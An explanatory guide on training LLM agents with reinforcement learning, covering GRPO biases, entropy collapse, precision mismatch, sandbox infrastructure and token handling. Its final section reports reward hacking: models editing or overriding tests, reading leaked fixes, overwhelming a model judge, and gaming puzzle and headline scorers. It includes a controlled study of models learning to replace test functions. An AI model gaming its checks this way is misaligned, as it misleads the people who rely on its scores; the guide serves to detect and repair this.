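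Choosing better tasks is cheaper. In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon dropped tasks that its model already solved and, in most stages, tasks that it never solved. An amateur can do the same by first running the untrained model on every task a few times.

### When the attempts become alike

A model can also create silent groups when its attempts become too similar. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It normally falls during RL as the model comes to favor what works. In the first GRPO run that *DAPO* describes, the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model fell so fast that its attempts at the same question became nearly identical, leaving few new approaches to learn from. The model scored 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model.

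Part of the cause was clipping, the rule that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the rule takes effect. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The rule therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens while likely ones can still become near-certain. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, a change called clip-higher.

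The paper added its changes one at a time:

| Training method | Competition score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore attempts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + penalise very long responses gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The competition has only 30 questions, and the gain from each change may depend on the order in which the changes were made, so the small gains mean little by themselves. But the six points gained by ignoring cut-off attempts should interest beginners, because an attempt that hits the length limit usually counts as a failure even if it was going well, and TRL's low default limit makes this common.

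*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also used clip-higher and dynamic sampling in a long training run, and found that clip-higher helped preserve entropy. kevtimova also saw a model produce very similar answers within a group, and suggests raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

### The echo trap

Agents can fall into repetitive behaviour over many turns. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on a betting game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the slippery-ice game Frozen Lake, and a simulated online shop. In the betting game and Sokoban, scores rose and later collapsed. The models reasoned about their choices in varied ways at first, but ended up repeating a few fixed phrases that had earned rewards earlier. *RAGEN* calls this the echo trap. The shopping agent avoided it, probably because it succeeded often from the beginning.

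The average reward gave little warning of collapse. In a Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, but the average didn't collapse until about step 90. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the change computed from the training data, also jumped at about step 90, and runs rarely recovered after such a jump. Someone watching only the average would have kept training for about 50 steps after the spread dropped, and might have had no checkpoint left from before the drop.

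The spread also shrinks when an agent solves nearly every task, so a shrinking spread doesn't always mean trouble. Entropy is ambiguous too, because it fell too fast in the *DAPO* run, while sudden rises often accompanied the collapse in *RAGEN*.

*RAGEN* addressed collapse by training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the length of the run. The filtering helped less with GRPO.

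*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, describes a failure that entropy can't reveal, called template collapse. The agents' reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but had little to do with the task. The team detected this by measuring how well the model could match each piece of reasoning to the task it came from. Across their runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy had a slightly negative one. An amateur can do a rough version by hand, by covering up the task descriptions and guessing which reasoning belongs to which task.

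*RAGEN-2* attributes collapse to groups of attempts at the same task that earn nearly equal rewards. These groups give almost no information about the task, but other terms in the training formula, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, still change the weights. Training on groups with more spread in their rewards raised the average best score across four tasks by 6.9 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. However, the score fell three points with GRPO on Frozen Lake, and the benefit disappeared when the game became mostly random, because luck then accounted for much of the spread.

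### Biases in the GRPO formula

The original GRPO formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two attempts fail, each with an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token in the short attempt gets a penalty of 0.0058, and each token in the long one gets 0.00058. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in separate experiments.

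This symptom is easy to mistake for success. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may have caused some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses throughout training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's original formula doesn't include it.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with that division, a small improvement on a task the model solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

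That extra weight can sometimes help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 tasks, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. The simulation contained no language model, but GRPO also beat Dr. GRPO on Frozen Lake in *RAGEN-2*, with a best score of 71% against 23%.

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier when the reward gives partial credit. If seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success in the group. A tiny difference in formatting could then affect training as strongly as solving the task.

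### Two probabilities for one token

The inference engine and the trainer round their arithmetic differently, so the trainer learns from attempts that a slightly different policy produced. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as a major cause of unstable training.

The standard correction uses the importance ratio:

ρ = probability according to the trainer ÷ probability according to the inference engine

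If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.45, ρ is 0.9, and the token counts for 10% less in the update. The ratio for a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a 5,000-token attempt had a ratio of 1.001, the attempt's ratio would be about 148. Real errors partly cancel, but long attempts can still have extreme ratios, and a few such attempts could dominate an update.

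Truncated importance sampling prevents this by replacing ρ with min(ρ, C), where C is a fixed cap. With a cap of 2, the attempt above would count twice as much as usual instead of 148 times. A masked version discards anything above the cap. According to Qi and colleagues, capping the ratio token by token can prolong training without fully stabilising it, while masking whole attempts is more stable but learns slowly. As implemented at the time, both methods added about 25% to the computation needed for training. Neither removes the mismatch, so the finished model still runs on an engine whose probabilities differ from those it was trained with.

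Qi and colleagues suggest changing the number format instead. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, can hold very large and very small numbers, but not precisely. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 for FP16, an older 16-bit format. Switching to FP16 made training more stable and raised rewards across five training methods, several model families and two frameworks, and with LoRA. The switch takes a few lines of code at most.

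FP16 can't hold numbers above about 65,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Training software handles the small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large factor, then dividing the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. The settings that Qi and colleagues list don't include a tool-using agent, but an agent's long attempts give rounding errors more chances to build up, so switching to FP16 seems worth trying.

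The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert in the trainer than in the engine, which may change the token's probability a lot. Routing replay records the engine's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts. Chang and colleagues used it on a model with 106 billion parameters and credit it, together with large batches, for stable RL. But they say some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, so it's hard to tell how much the replay contributed. Amateurs training small models at home will rarely need routing replay, because most of those models have no router.

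A model that reuses old attempts also learns from a slightly different policy. kevtimova recommends using each batch of attempts for several updates, which made training smoother and saved GPU time. But *RAGEN* found that agents learned faster and did better on other tasks when every update used fresh attempts than when five or ten updates shared a batch. kevtimova's model wrote code in a single response and the post gives no measurements, so fresh attempts are the safer choice for an agent if the builder has enough GPU time.

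### A comparison of whole recipes

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tested many training choices on three kinds of task: TextWorld text adventures, simulated household chores, and real software repairs. It used eight H100s and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on two text adventures, an easy one that takes four steps to solve and a harder one that takes eight.

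| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, easy game | 7 billion parameters, harder game |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 28% |
| PPO | 88% | 72% |
| RLOO | 51% | 47% |
| GRPO | 18% | 36% |
| Reinforce++ | 18% | 33% |

RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Reinforce++ also has no critic, but it adjusts the advantages across the whole batch. The guide concludes that PPO and GRPO beat RLOO, but its own results support this for PPO and contradict it for GRPO.

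GRPO's result may also be weak evidence about the method. Bay and Yearick prove that the advantages in GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor and the division by the standard deviation, which seems too small a change to explain a gap of 33 points. The guide's default settings give RLOO a batch size of 256, and GRPO a batch size of 16 with four attempts per task. If these runs used those defaults, silent groups could explain much of the gap, because about half of all groups of four are silent at a 15% success rate. Still, the results are a reason to consider PPO for a small agent when there is enough memory for a critic.

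The guide also recommends starting with easier tasks. A model trained in a game with eight rooms and three objects later succeeded 51% of the time with twelve objects, the same as a model trained directly on the harder game. This shows that skills carry over, though the guide didn't test training on easy tasks first and then on hard ones. The advice still makes sense because easier tasks produce fewer silent groups.

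Example solutions greatly reduce the amount of RL practice a model needs. A model that imitated 60 solutions and then made 400 RL attempts solved 85% of the easy games, while a model that made 5,000 attempts without examples solved 88%. On the harder game, the model with examples scored 59% and the one without scored 12%. A third model, which imitated 100 solutions and had no RL, scored 95% on the easy games and 55% on the harder one. With 100 test games, the difference between 59% and 55% could easily be chance, so these results are weak evidence for the guide's claim that RL is essential for harder tasks. Models collapsed quickly when the examples came from a different environment than the RL. This happened to models that imitated solutions to household chores before starting RL on text adventures, and to models that did the reverse.

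For software repairs, the choice of reward made the biggest difference. A reward only for passing every test left the score at its starting value of about 4%. A reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%, while rewards from tests written by GPT-4.1 raised it to only 9%. When a model rarely passes every test, all the attempts in most groups get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit lets the rewards differ. The 22% probably overstates this reward's benefit, however, because the guide tested the model on only 25 repairs and measured success by the share of tests passed, which the model had been trained to increase.

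More frequent rewards didn't always help. On another set of text adventures, a model trained with PPO succeeded 41% of the time with a single reward at the end, 29% with occasional rewards along the way, and 58% with rewards at nearly every step. Hugging Face found that pass-or-fail rewards worked better than partial credit in Wordle and Sudoku. A sensible rule is to start with pass or fail if the model sometimes succeeds, and to add partial credit if it almost never does.

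### What a loss of zero means

Someone used to supervised learning will naturally look at the loss first. In *When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars*, Basha (2026) describes building an IT-support agent with seven tools at a weekend hackathon. During training, the loss had been at 0.0 for half an hour. Basha knew that a flat loss in supervised learning means the model has finished learning, but took it in RL as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. The outputs seemed to confirm this. The agent was writing about the making of *Star Wars*, and a mistake in the length reward was giving it credit for any answer over 400 characters.

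Basha was right about the agent, but the loss wasn't evidence for it. In the first update after the model generates its attempts, the trainer's and the engine's probabilities should be almost equal. The basic GRPO loss is then minus the average advantage, which is always zero. The model still learns, because the change to the weights is

update = σ × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

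where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and an attempt's direction is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. Basha notes later in the same post that a GRPO loss hovers around zero throughout training.

A loss of zero therefore cannot distinguish a healthy run from a batch of silent groups or an agent that writes about films. The spread of rewards would reveal the silent groups, but only the text showed what Basha's agent was doing. kevtimova likewise read the outputs and found very long answers and sudden changes of language that the reward had not shown.

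The gradient norm is easier to read than the loss, but its changes are harder to explain. kevtimova saw it jump suddenly and attributed the jump to noisy rewards. The echo trap produces the same jump, and a mismatch between the trainer and the engine might too. kevtimova doesn't describe a test to distinguish these causes.

### What the default settings prevent

Current software best handles faults that don't depend on the task. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues wrote that verl and many other frameworks lacked the standard importance-ratio corrections. TRL corrects for the mismatch with vLLM by default, so its users may never have to learn about it. Users can remove the length bias or change the clipping limits with one or two settings, but they have to know that these problems exist.

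It is less clear whether to penalize the model for drifting from the original. TRL leaves this penalty off, kevtimova's training was faster and steadier without it, and *RAGEN* got better results after removing it. But when the *Practitioner's Guide* increased the penalty tenfold in a PPO run, with other settings unchanged, success on the text adventures rose from 43% to 78%. A beginner whose agent keeps collapsing has reason to try switching it on.

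No default setting can ensure that the tasks are suitable. Discarding silent groups, as andrewlngdn did, doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves. To recognise the echo trap or an exploited reward, someone also has to read the attempts and know what good work looks like.

A beginner who logs the spread of rewards and the gradient norm, and occasionally reads a few attempts, can usually tell when a run is going wrong. Finding the cause is harder because it often means repeating the run with one setting changed. At two days a run, as in tsnewnami's project, testing five possible causes would take ten days.

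## What makes multi-turn tool use hard to engineer?

Even with a stable training method, a run can fail because of the infrastructure around the model. A coding agent needs a fresh sandbox for every attempt, and hundreds of attempts may run at once. In the coding-agent stage of Rufus-Air, Amazon's open training recipe, Chang and colleagues gave the model a single tool, which runs a shell command. Each attempt took tens to hundreds of commands. The table shows one such attempt from start to finish.

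| Step | What can break |
|---|---|
| Start a sandbox with the task's files | A package is missing, or the machine has no room for another sandbox |
| Generate a command | The attempt reaches its token limit halfway through the command |
| Run the command | The command hangs, or the connection drops |
| Append the output to the history | A long log fills the model's context, or the software alters earlier tokens |
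| Repeat, perhaps 100 times | Every fault above gets another chance |
| Run the tests | The tests time out, or they reject every solution |
| Destroy the sandbox | Leftover sandboxes use up memory until new ones can't start |

Some task environments are faulty before the agent does anything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, checked a public collection of 14,601 command-line environments and found 6.9% invalid, mostly because they failed a test of their starting state.

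If the connection drops after the agent issues a command, the software may not be able to tell whether the command ran. Resending a command that adds a line to a file, for example, might add the line twice. Chang and colleagues' software retries only when the failure shows that the command never started. Otherwise it returns an error to the agent, which decides what to do. The software also cuts long tool results to a fixed length. The team prepared a snapshot of each task's sandbox before training, so a new copy was ready in seconds.

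### How small faults add up

If 1% of tool calls fail for infrastructure reasons, about 39% of 50-call attempts will contain at least one such failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), as will about 87% of 200-call attempts. For 95% of 200-call attempts to avoid such failures, at most about one call in 3,900 can fail. These figures assume that failures are independent, but real ones often cluster because one overloaded server can spoil a whole batch.

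An agent can recover from many faults by reading the error and trying again. Faults do the most damage when they end the attempt and the reward function records a 0. If the model solves a task in all eight attempts, the group should not change the weights. But if one sandbox crashes before the tests run, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and training makes its commands less likely even though they were good. Long attempts and slow commands run into more faults, so the model could also learn to stop early or to avoid running test suites.

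Chang and colleagues label such attempts "aborted" and remove them from the group before calculating the advantages. An amateur can do the same in a few lines of code if the sandbox reports a crash differently from a failed test. Removing them prevents the false lesson, but an unreliable sandbox still skews the training data. If every fault ended an attempt, a fault rate of 1% per call would leave 90% of ten-call attempts but only 13% of 200-call attempts, and the model would train mostly on short ones.

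### Training only on what the model wrote

The trainer receives each attempt as one long sequence of tokens, but the model wrote only some of them. For example, the model writes `ls tests`, the sandbox returns `test_dates.py`, and the model then writes `cat tests/test_dates.py`. A loss mask marks every token in the two commands with 1 and every token in the sandbox's reply with 0, and the trainer leaves the tokens marked 0 out of the loss. Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also make the model more likely to write `test_dates.py` itself after `ls tests`, so it could learn to invent tool results instead of waiting for them.

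Li and colleagues measured the effect of masking in one system by comparing the gradient from the tokens that the model had demonstrably written with the gradient from the full response. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.076, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. The unmasked gradient was also 2.8 times as large. A beginner who forgot the mask would therefore make mostly the wrong changes to the model, and the program would run without an error.

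The mask is easiest to build during the attempt, when the software has a record of where each piece of text came from. According to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), recovering this information afterwards requires separate code for each model family.

### The same text in different tokens

To run a tool call, the software has to turn the model's tokens into text. A natural design keeps the whole conversation as text and converts it back into tokens for training, but this loop, which Hugging Face says "everyone writes first", has a subtle fault.

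A model can often produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of "The", which is a single token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, although "T" and "he" are also tokens. If the model generates "T" and then "he", converting the text back into tokens gives the single token "The". The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token that the model never chose. This problem is called retokenization drift, after vLLM's post *No More Retokenization Drift*, which describes it.

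Tool calls create more opportunities for drift. The software may write a call back into the history with different spacing or argument order. The chat template, which adds markers to separate the parts of a conversation, can also change earlier text. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before the latest tool call, then removes it when the tool result arrives.

The simple kind of drift seems fairly harmless. When Dong and Qin converted the outputs of four models to text and back, the tokens changed in at most 5.2% of attempts, and at most 0.08% of all tokens differed. They also deliberately split about one token in 25, which is about 50 times as many changed tokens as they found in ordinary conversion. This moved an update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch of attempts would have. They then compared 18 pairs of training runs, with a tenth of the tokens split in one run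 of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

Those models answered single questions without tools. When Dong and Qin rewrote nine sample tool calls, the text itself changed in all nine, so drift is probably worse for agents. *AT²PO* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent, identified drift as a key source of instability. Keeping the original tokens removed that source of instability, but others remained.

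The remedy is to keep the model's tokens in a list and never recreate them from text. The software reads the text only to identify which tool to run, then adds the tokens of the tool's result to the list. LMSYS (2026) calls this token-in, token-out. It works as long as adding a tool result doesn't make the chat template change anything earlier. Hugging Face tested this for 19 model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3 needs a one-line change to its template.

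Agents that shorten their own history are harder to train. A long-running coding agent may replace dozens of turns with a short summary, so the history behind its later commands is not one continuous transcript that the model produced. Hugging Face's workaround treats everything up to the last summary as a prompt and trains only on what comes after it, which can leave a few hundred tokens to learn from out of tens of thousands. Training on every model call separately, with its exact prompt, keeps more of the data. But *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) warns that this wastes computation, because the trainer repeatedly processes the long text that the calls share.

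### Training inside a finished product

People use coding agents through a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages its history. Many projects train a model in a simple harness and then use it in a more elaborate production harness. Li and colleagues argue that this prepares the model for the wrong conditions, because the production harness adds memories, rewrites the history and recovers from errors in ways the simple one doesn't.

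A builder could instead record the production harness's traffic and train on the log. But such a harness also calls the model in the background, for instance to summarise the conversation or update its memory, so the log mixes these calls with the agent's own decisions.

Li and colleagues' system connects KCoder, a production coding agent, directly to the training software. Whenever KCoder requests the model's next output, the training software generates it and records the exact tokens. A training mode turns off summaries, memory updates and other background calls. To check that none remain, an automatic test has KCoder make one tool call and fails unless the model receives exactly two requests.

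The system also compares each new prompt with the tokens it has recorded. If they match, it trains on the outputs as usual. If a difference begins inside the model's latest output, it excludes that output from training. If the difference begins earlier, it starts a new branch of the attempt.

The paper's main comparison doesn't measure the benefit of all this, because both sets of runs used the same carefully recorded data and differed only in the rule for updating the weights. The final agents solved 37 and 44 of 100 test tasks at two model sizes, against 34 and 41 for the comparison runs. With one run per rule at each size, a lead of three tasks could easily be chance. The gradient measurement shows that careless data distorts training, but the paper doesn't measure how many more tasks a faithfully trained agent would solve. Training with KCoder's summaries and memory switched off also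 differs from ordinary use.

Amateurs can avoid most of this work by using one simple harness for both training and everyday use. Careful recording matters more when training a model inside an existing coding agent.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time. If seven attempts take 10 minutes and the eighth takes 40, an ordinary GRPO program waits the full 40 minutes before it updates the weights. For the last 30 minutes, the inference engine works on a single attempt.

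*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste on eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. Four GPUs generated attempts and four trained the model, and the training GPUs sat idle for 49.5% of each step.

Asynchronous generation reduces the waiting by starting the next batch of attempts while the trainer works on the previous one. The new attempts come from a stale policy, a version of the model that is at least one update old. In a fully asynchronous system, the weights can change partway through an attempt. Importance ratios correct for some of the difference, but *RTPO* (2026) argues that the usual token-by-token clipping isn't enough on long tasks.

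ThunderSync reduces the waiting without using stale attempts. GRPO seems to need every reward in a group before it can train on any attempt, since each advantage depends on the group's average. But most of the work goes into calculating S, the change in the weights that would make an attempt more likely, and S doesn't depend on the other attempts. The group's update can be written as

update = (sum of reward × S − mean reward × sum of S) ÷ (group size × standard deviation)

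As soon as each attempt finishes, the trainer calculates its S and adds it to the two running sums, so little work remains when the last attempt ends. The update is mathematically the same as ordinary GRPO's.

ThunderSync cut the average training step from about 22 minutes to 11.5 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 300 turns per attempt. The model reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software repairs, after 121 GPU-hours instead of 234. A repair counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Asynchronous training was almost as fast per step, but after 128 GPU-hours it scored 1.27 to 2.47 points lower than ThunderSync across two tests and two training methods. The largest gap is about 12 of the 500 repairs, so the time saving is much clearer than the accuracy gain.

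Someone with one GPU has less to gain, because the trainer and the inference engine usually alternate on the same card. Limiting the turns and minutes per attempt is a simpler way to deal with stragglers.

### What a well-equipped team got

This kind of training can be expensive even when the engineering works. For the coding-agent stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used 128 H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each training step used 32 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 1,024 in total. Two people built the sandbox service, which can run about 10,000 sandboxes at once and costs roughly $10,000 a month to maintain, not counting the GPUs. A third person built the harness.

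The team trained on about 4,000 tasks and left another 10,000 unused because it had limited computing time. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 38.8% to 40.2%, or about one more task out of 89, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8%. After two further training stages, its SWE-bench Verified score was back to 65.6%, but its Terminal-Bench score had risen to 42.7%.

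These results may understate what RL can teach a coding agent, because the run was short and the model was already good at the work, partly from imitating about 549,000 coding-agent examples. andrewlngdn's debugging agent improved far more on two GPUs, but it started from a much lower score and needed at most eight turns in a simple interpreter.

Simpler environments can also give more training for the same effort. In the stage before this one, Chang and colleagues trained the model to use tools that read and change small databases. Training on about 2,000 tasks raised its scores on two tests of general tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Given the choice, an amateur should probably pick tasks that need only a small database over tasks that need a full Linux machine.

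### Which parts still need a specialist

Current software handles much of the token processing. vLLM can return the exact tokens of the prompt and response. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework, lets the agent exchange ordinary text messages while the server stores the tokens and their probabilities. *ProRL Agent* (2026) runs attempts as a separate service and also preserves the tokens throughout. *Polar* (2026) and an experimental trainer in TRL can train a model through an existing harness. Fireworks AI's *Agentic RL* describes a hosted service that returns attempts with the loss mask already aligned.

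Existing tools also help with scheduling and sandboxes. verl and SkyRL include asynchronous training, and Chang and colleagues built their sandbox service on E2B, which is free software. Polar uses separate groups of workers to start sandboxes, run agents and score the results.

Someone still has to keep these parts running together. Distributed-systems experience is most useful when sandboxes run across several machines, when a few attempts in every thousand hang, or when new weights reach some inference engines but not others. Wang had trouble with stuck agents and weight updates even with Polar. Programmers who have run large web services will recognise many of these problems, even if they know little about machine learning.

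A small project can avoid many of these problems by keeping everything on one machine. With 64 sandboxes, the work is mostly setting time limits, deleting old sandboxes and recording why each attempt ended. The builder can also test the setup before paying for GPU time by running 50 harmless commands in each sandbox, with all the sandboxes running at once. At a 1% fault rate, about 32 of the 3,200 commands would fail.

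## How do homemade environments reward the wrong behaviour?

An environment can run without crashing and still give high scores to bad work. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to score well in a way the designer didn't intend, without doing the task. Someone testing a scoring program tries some sensible answers and a few obvious mistakes, but during training the model produces tens of thousands of answers, many of them strange. Training then makes whatever scored well more likely.

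An exploit that is very rare at first can still become common during training. In the experiments behind Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly gave extra reward for the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of the stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps. Someone who read 50 of the early stories would have had about an 8% chance of seeing it. But each step used 128 stories, so the word initially appeared about once every five steps, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. The company planted this bonus on purpose, but a mistake in a scoring program works the same way.

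### False passes, false failures and weak rewards

If a scoring fault passes bad work, the model can learn to exploit it (reward hacking). Scoring can also fail good work, which teaches the model to avoid the right behaviour, as the misspelled province in Strick van Linschoten's answer key would have done. Even when the reward is accurate, the model can't learn from it if every attempt gets the same score.

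Reward hacking usually looks like success on a chart, while a weak reward gives a flat line from the start. A false failure is harder to spot. The reward may rise and then level off too low, or the agent may stop using one of its tools. Telling these problems apart matters because their fixes can conflict. For example, partial credit strengthens a weak reward but also gives the model more ways to score without finishing the task.

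Random scoring errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose the grader passes good attempts with probability t and bad ones with probability f, and the model succeeds with probability p. Then

average reward = f + (t − f) × p

If a grader passes 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), raising the success rate from 30% to 40% raises the average reward from 0.41 to 0.48. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. This may not hold when the grader's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that systematic false passes can stall training or make it collapse. In one study it cites, making half of the graders too lenient lowered the model's real ability by 7 points.

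### A word puzzle and a headline

At OpenPipe, the company behind the email agent, an engineer tried to train a model to play *Connections*, a New York Times puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. According to Corbitt, the model made no progress until about step 40, when the reward shot up. The engineer announced that the model had solved the game, but when the team read its answers, they found that it was putting every word in every group. The scoring code never checked that a group had only four words, so this answer got a perfect score.

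Corbitt had a similar experience when training a model to write headlines for Hacker News, a technology forum. The reward came from a second model that predicted how many votes a headline would get. For about a thousand steps the headlines improved, both by the score and in Corbitt's judgement. At around step 1,200 the reward jumped because the model had begun to ignore the articles and give each one the same headline, "Google lays off 80% of workforce". Corbitt fixed this by adding another model to check whether the article supported the headline.

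Both faults were simple once someone had seen the output, and in each case the sudden jump was the clue.

### The finance agent

The builder of the 2026 finance agent mentioned earlier was on a second RL project and ran into several faults at once. The agent answered questions about share prices, company filings and news by calling tools. Sometimes it passed a number, such as 12345, where a tool expected a share symbol, such as NVDA. The scoring code crashed when it tried to convert the number to capital letters. The training framework, verl, caught the error and gave the attempt a default low score, so the run continued as normal. The agent learned to avoid those tool calls entirely.

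A low score for a malformed call is reasonable in itself, but GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training also penalised the choice of tool, which may have been right. It would have been better if the tool had returned an error message the agent could act on, and if an unexpected crash in the scoring code had stopped the run.

The builder also added a length penalty to shorten responses, and blames it for multi-turn behaviour never working. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.001. A correct attempt that takes three turns and 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, which is less than the −0.1 for a wrong guess of 100 tokens. The penalty may not have been the only cause, because the training examples also showed the agent making all its tool calls in one turn.

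OpenPipe rewarded its email agent for using fewer turns, and in that case it worked. The agent first rose to more than six turns per question, then came to use fewer than any of the commercial models. OpenPipe kept this bonus very small compared with the reward for a correct answer. The finance builder ended up with a stricter rule, giving the agent an efficiency bonus only if its answer was right.

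Two other faults came from adding up partial scores. The agent could call the right tool for the right company, report the wrong number from the result, and still earn points for the tool call. It also learned to write a tool call and then answer from memory without waiting for the result. The builder fixed both by making later points depend on earlier conditions.

### Common causes and repairs

Most faults in homemade environments belong to a few familiar types.

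| Cause | What the rollouts look like | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see or edit | It changes a test file, exits before the tests run, or copies the expected values into its code | Run the original tests on a clean copy after the attempt |
| Partial credit | Correct early steps lead to wrong answers again and again | Cap the partial credit, or make it depend on the result |
| Format bonus | Neat output has little in it | Require the format without giving points for it |
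| Model as judge | One phrase or odd style turns up in unrelated answers | Add a check for that fault and compare with another judge |
| Leaked answers | The agent looks for an existing solution instead of working | Remove old versions and restrict the network |
| One fixed date in the data | The agent assumes the same day in every task | Vary the dates in both the tasks and the stored data |

Every training example for the finance agent gave the date as 2 May 2026, so in live use the agent treated each question as if it were asked on that day and couldn't handle other dates.

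Model judges can fail in ways that no human reader would. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes simulated environments for agents, reports that an agent learned during RL to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a general style check stopped this.

Leaked answers are common in software repair, because the real project has often published the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that was supposed to repair a testing library but installed a released version and read the code there. The developers cleaned up the environments and restricted access. They then ran a separate "hack agent" against the environments, and repeated the process until it could find no working exploit.

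Fixing one fault in a reward can introduce another. priyaaaaaasharmaaaaa's *Teaching an LLM to Manage Software Sprints* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that assigns tasks to a simulated team of programmers. The environment's rewards were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 3 and dividing by 5. Skipping a turn then scored 0.59, above the supposedly neutral 0.5, so the builder subtracted 0.20 whenever the agent skipped while work was waiting.

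| Action | Original reward | Rescaled | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a task that is finished on time | +1.5 to +2.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Skip while work is waiting | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Attempt an assignment that the server rejects | −0.10 to −0.15 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.58 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the neutral value shouldn't matter much. But the repair also changed the order in which the actions rank, which does affect what the agent learns. An agent now scores better for an impossible assignment than for skipping, even though repeated impossible assignments were one of the two failures the builder set out to fix. priyaaaaaasharmaaaaa's own advice is to work out the score of every type of action and check that the scores rank as intended. The post gives no results for the trained agent.

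### How often models learn an exploit

Controlled experiments have produced very different results. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the scoring. The model could replace the tests by defining a function with the same name as the test function. The prompt gave the name but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. It found the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and by step 200 it was using it on 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the flaw almost never did this. The runs used LoRA and took about three hours on four data-centre GPUs, so an amateur could easily run into the same problem.

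EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found nearly the opposite with two larger models from the same family. EleutherAI wrote about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and the models learned to use them very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests had missed. The most likely reason for the difference is that a single exploit worked on every problem in the first experiment, while each exploit in the second worked on only some. A homemade environment usually has one scoring function for all its tasks, which makes it more like the first.

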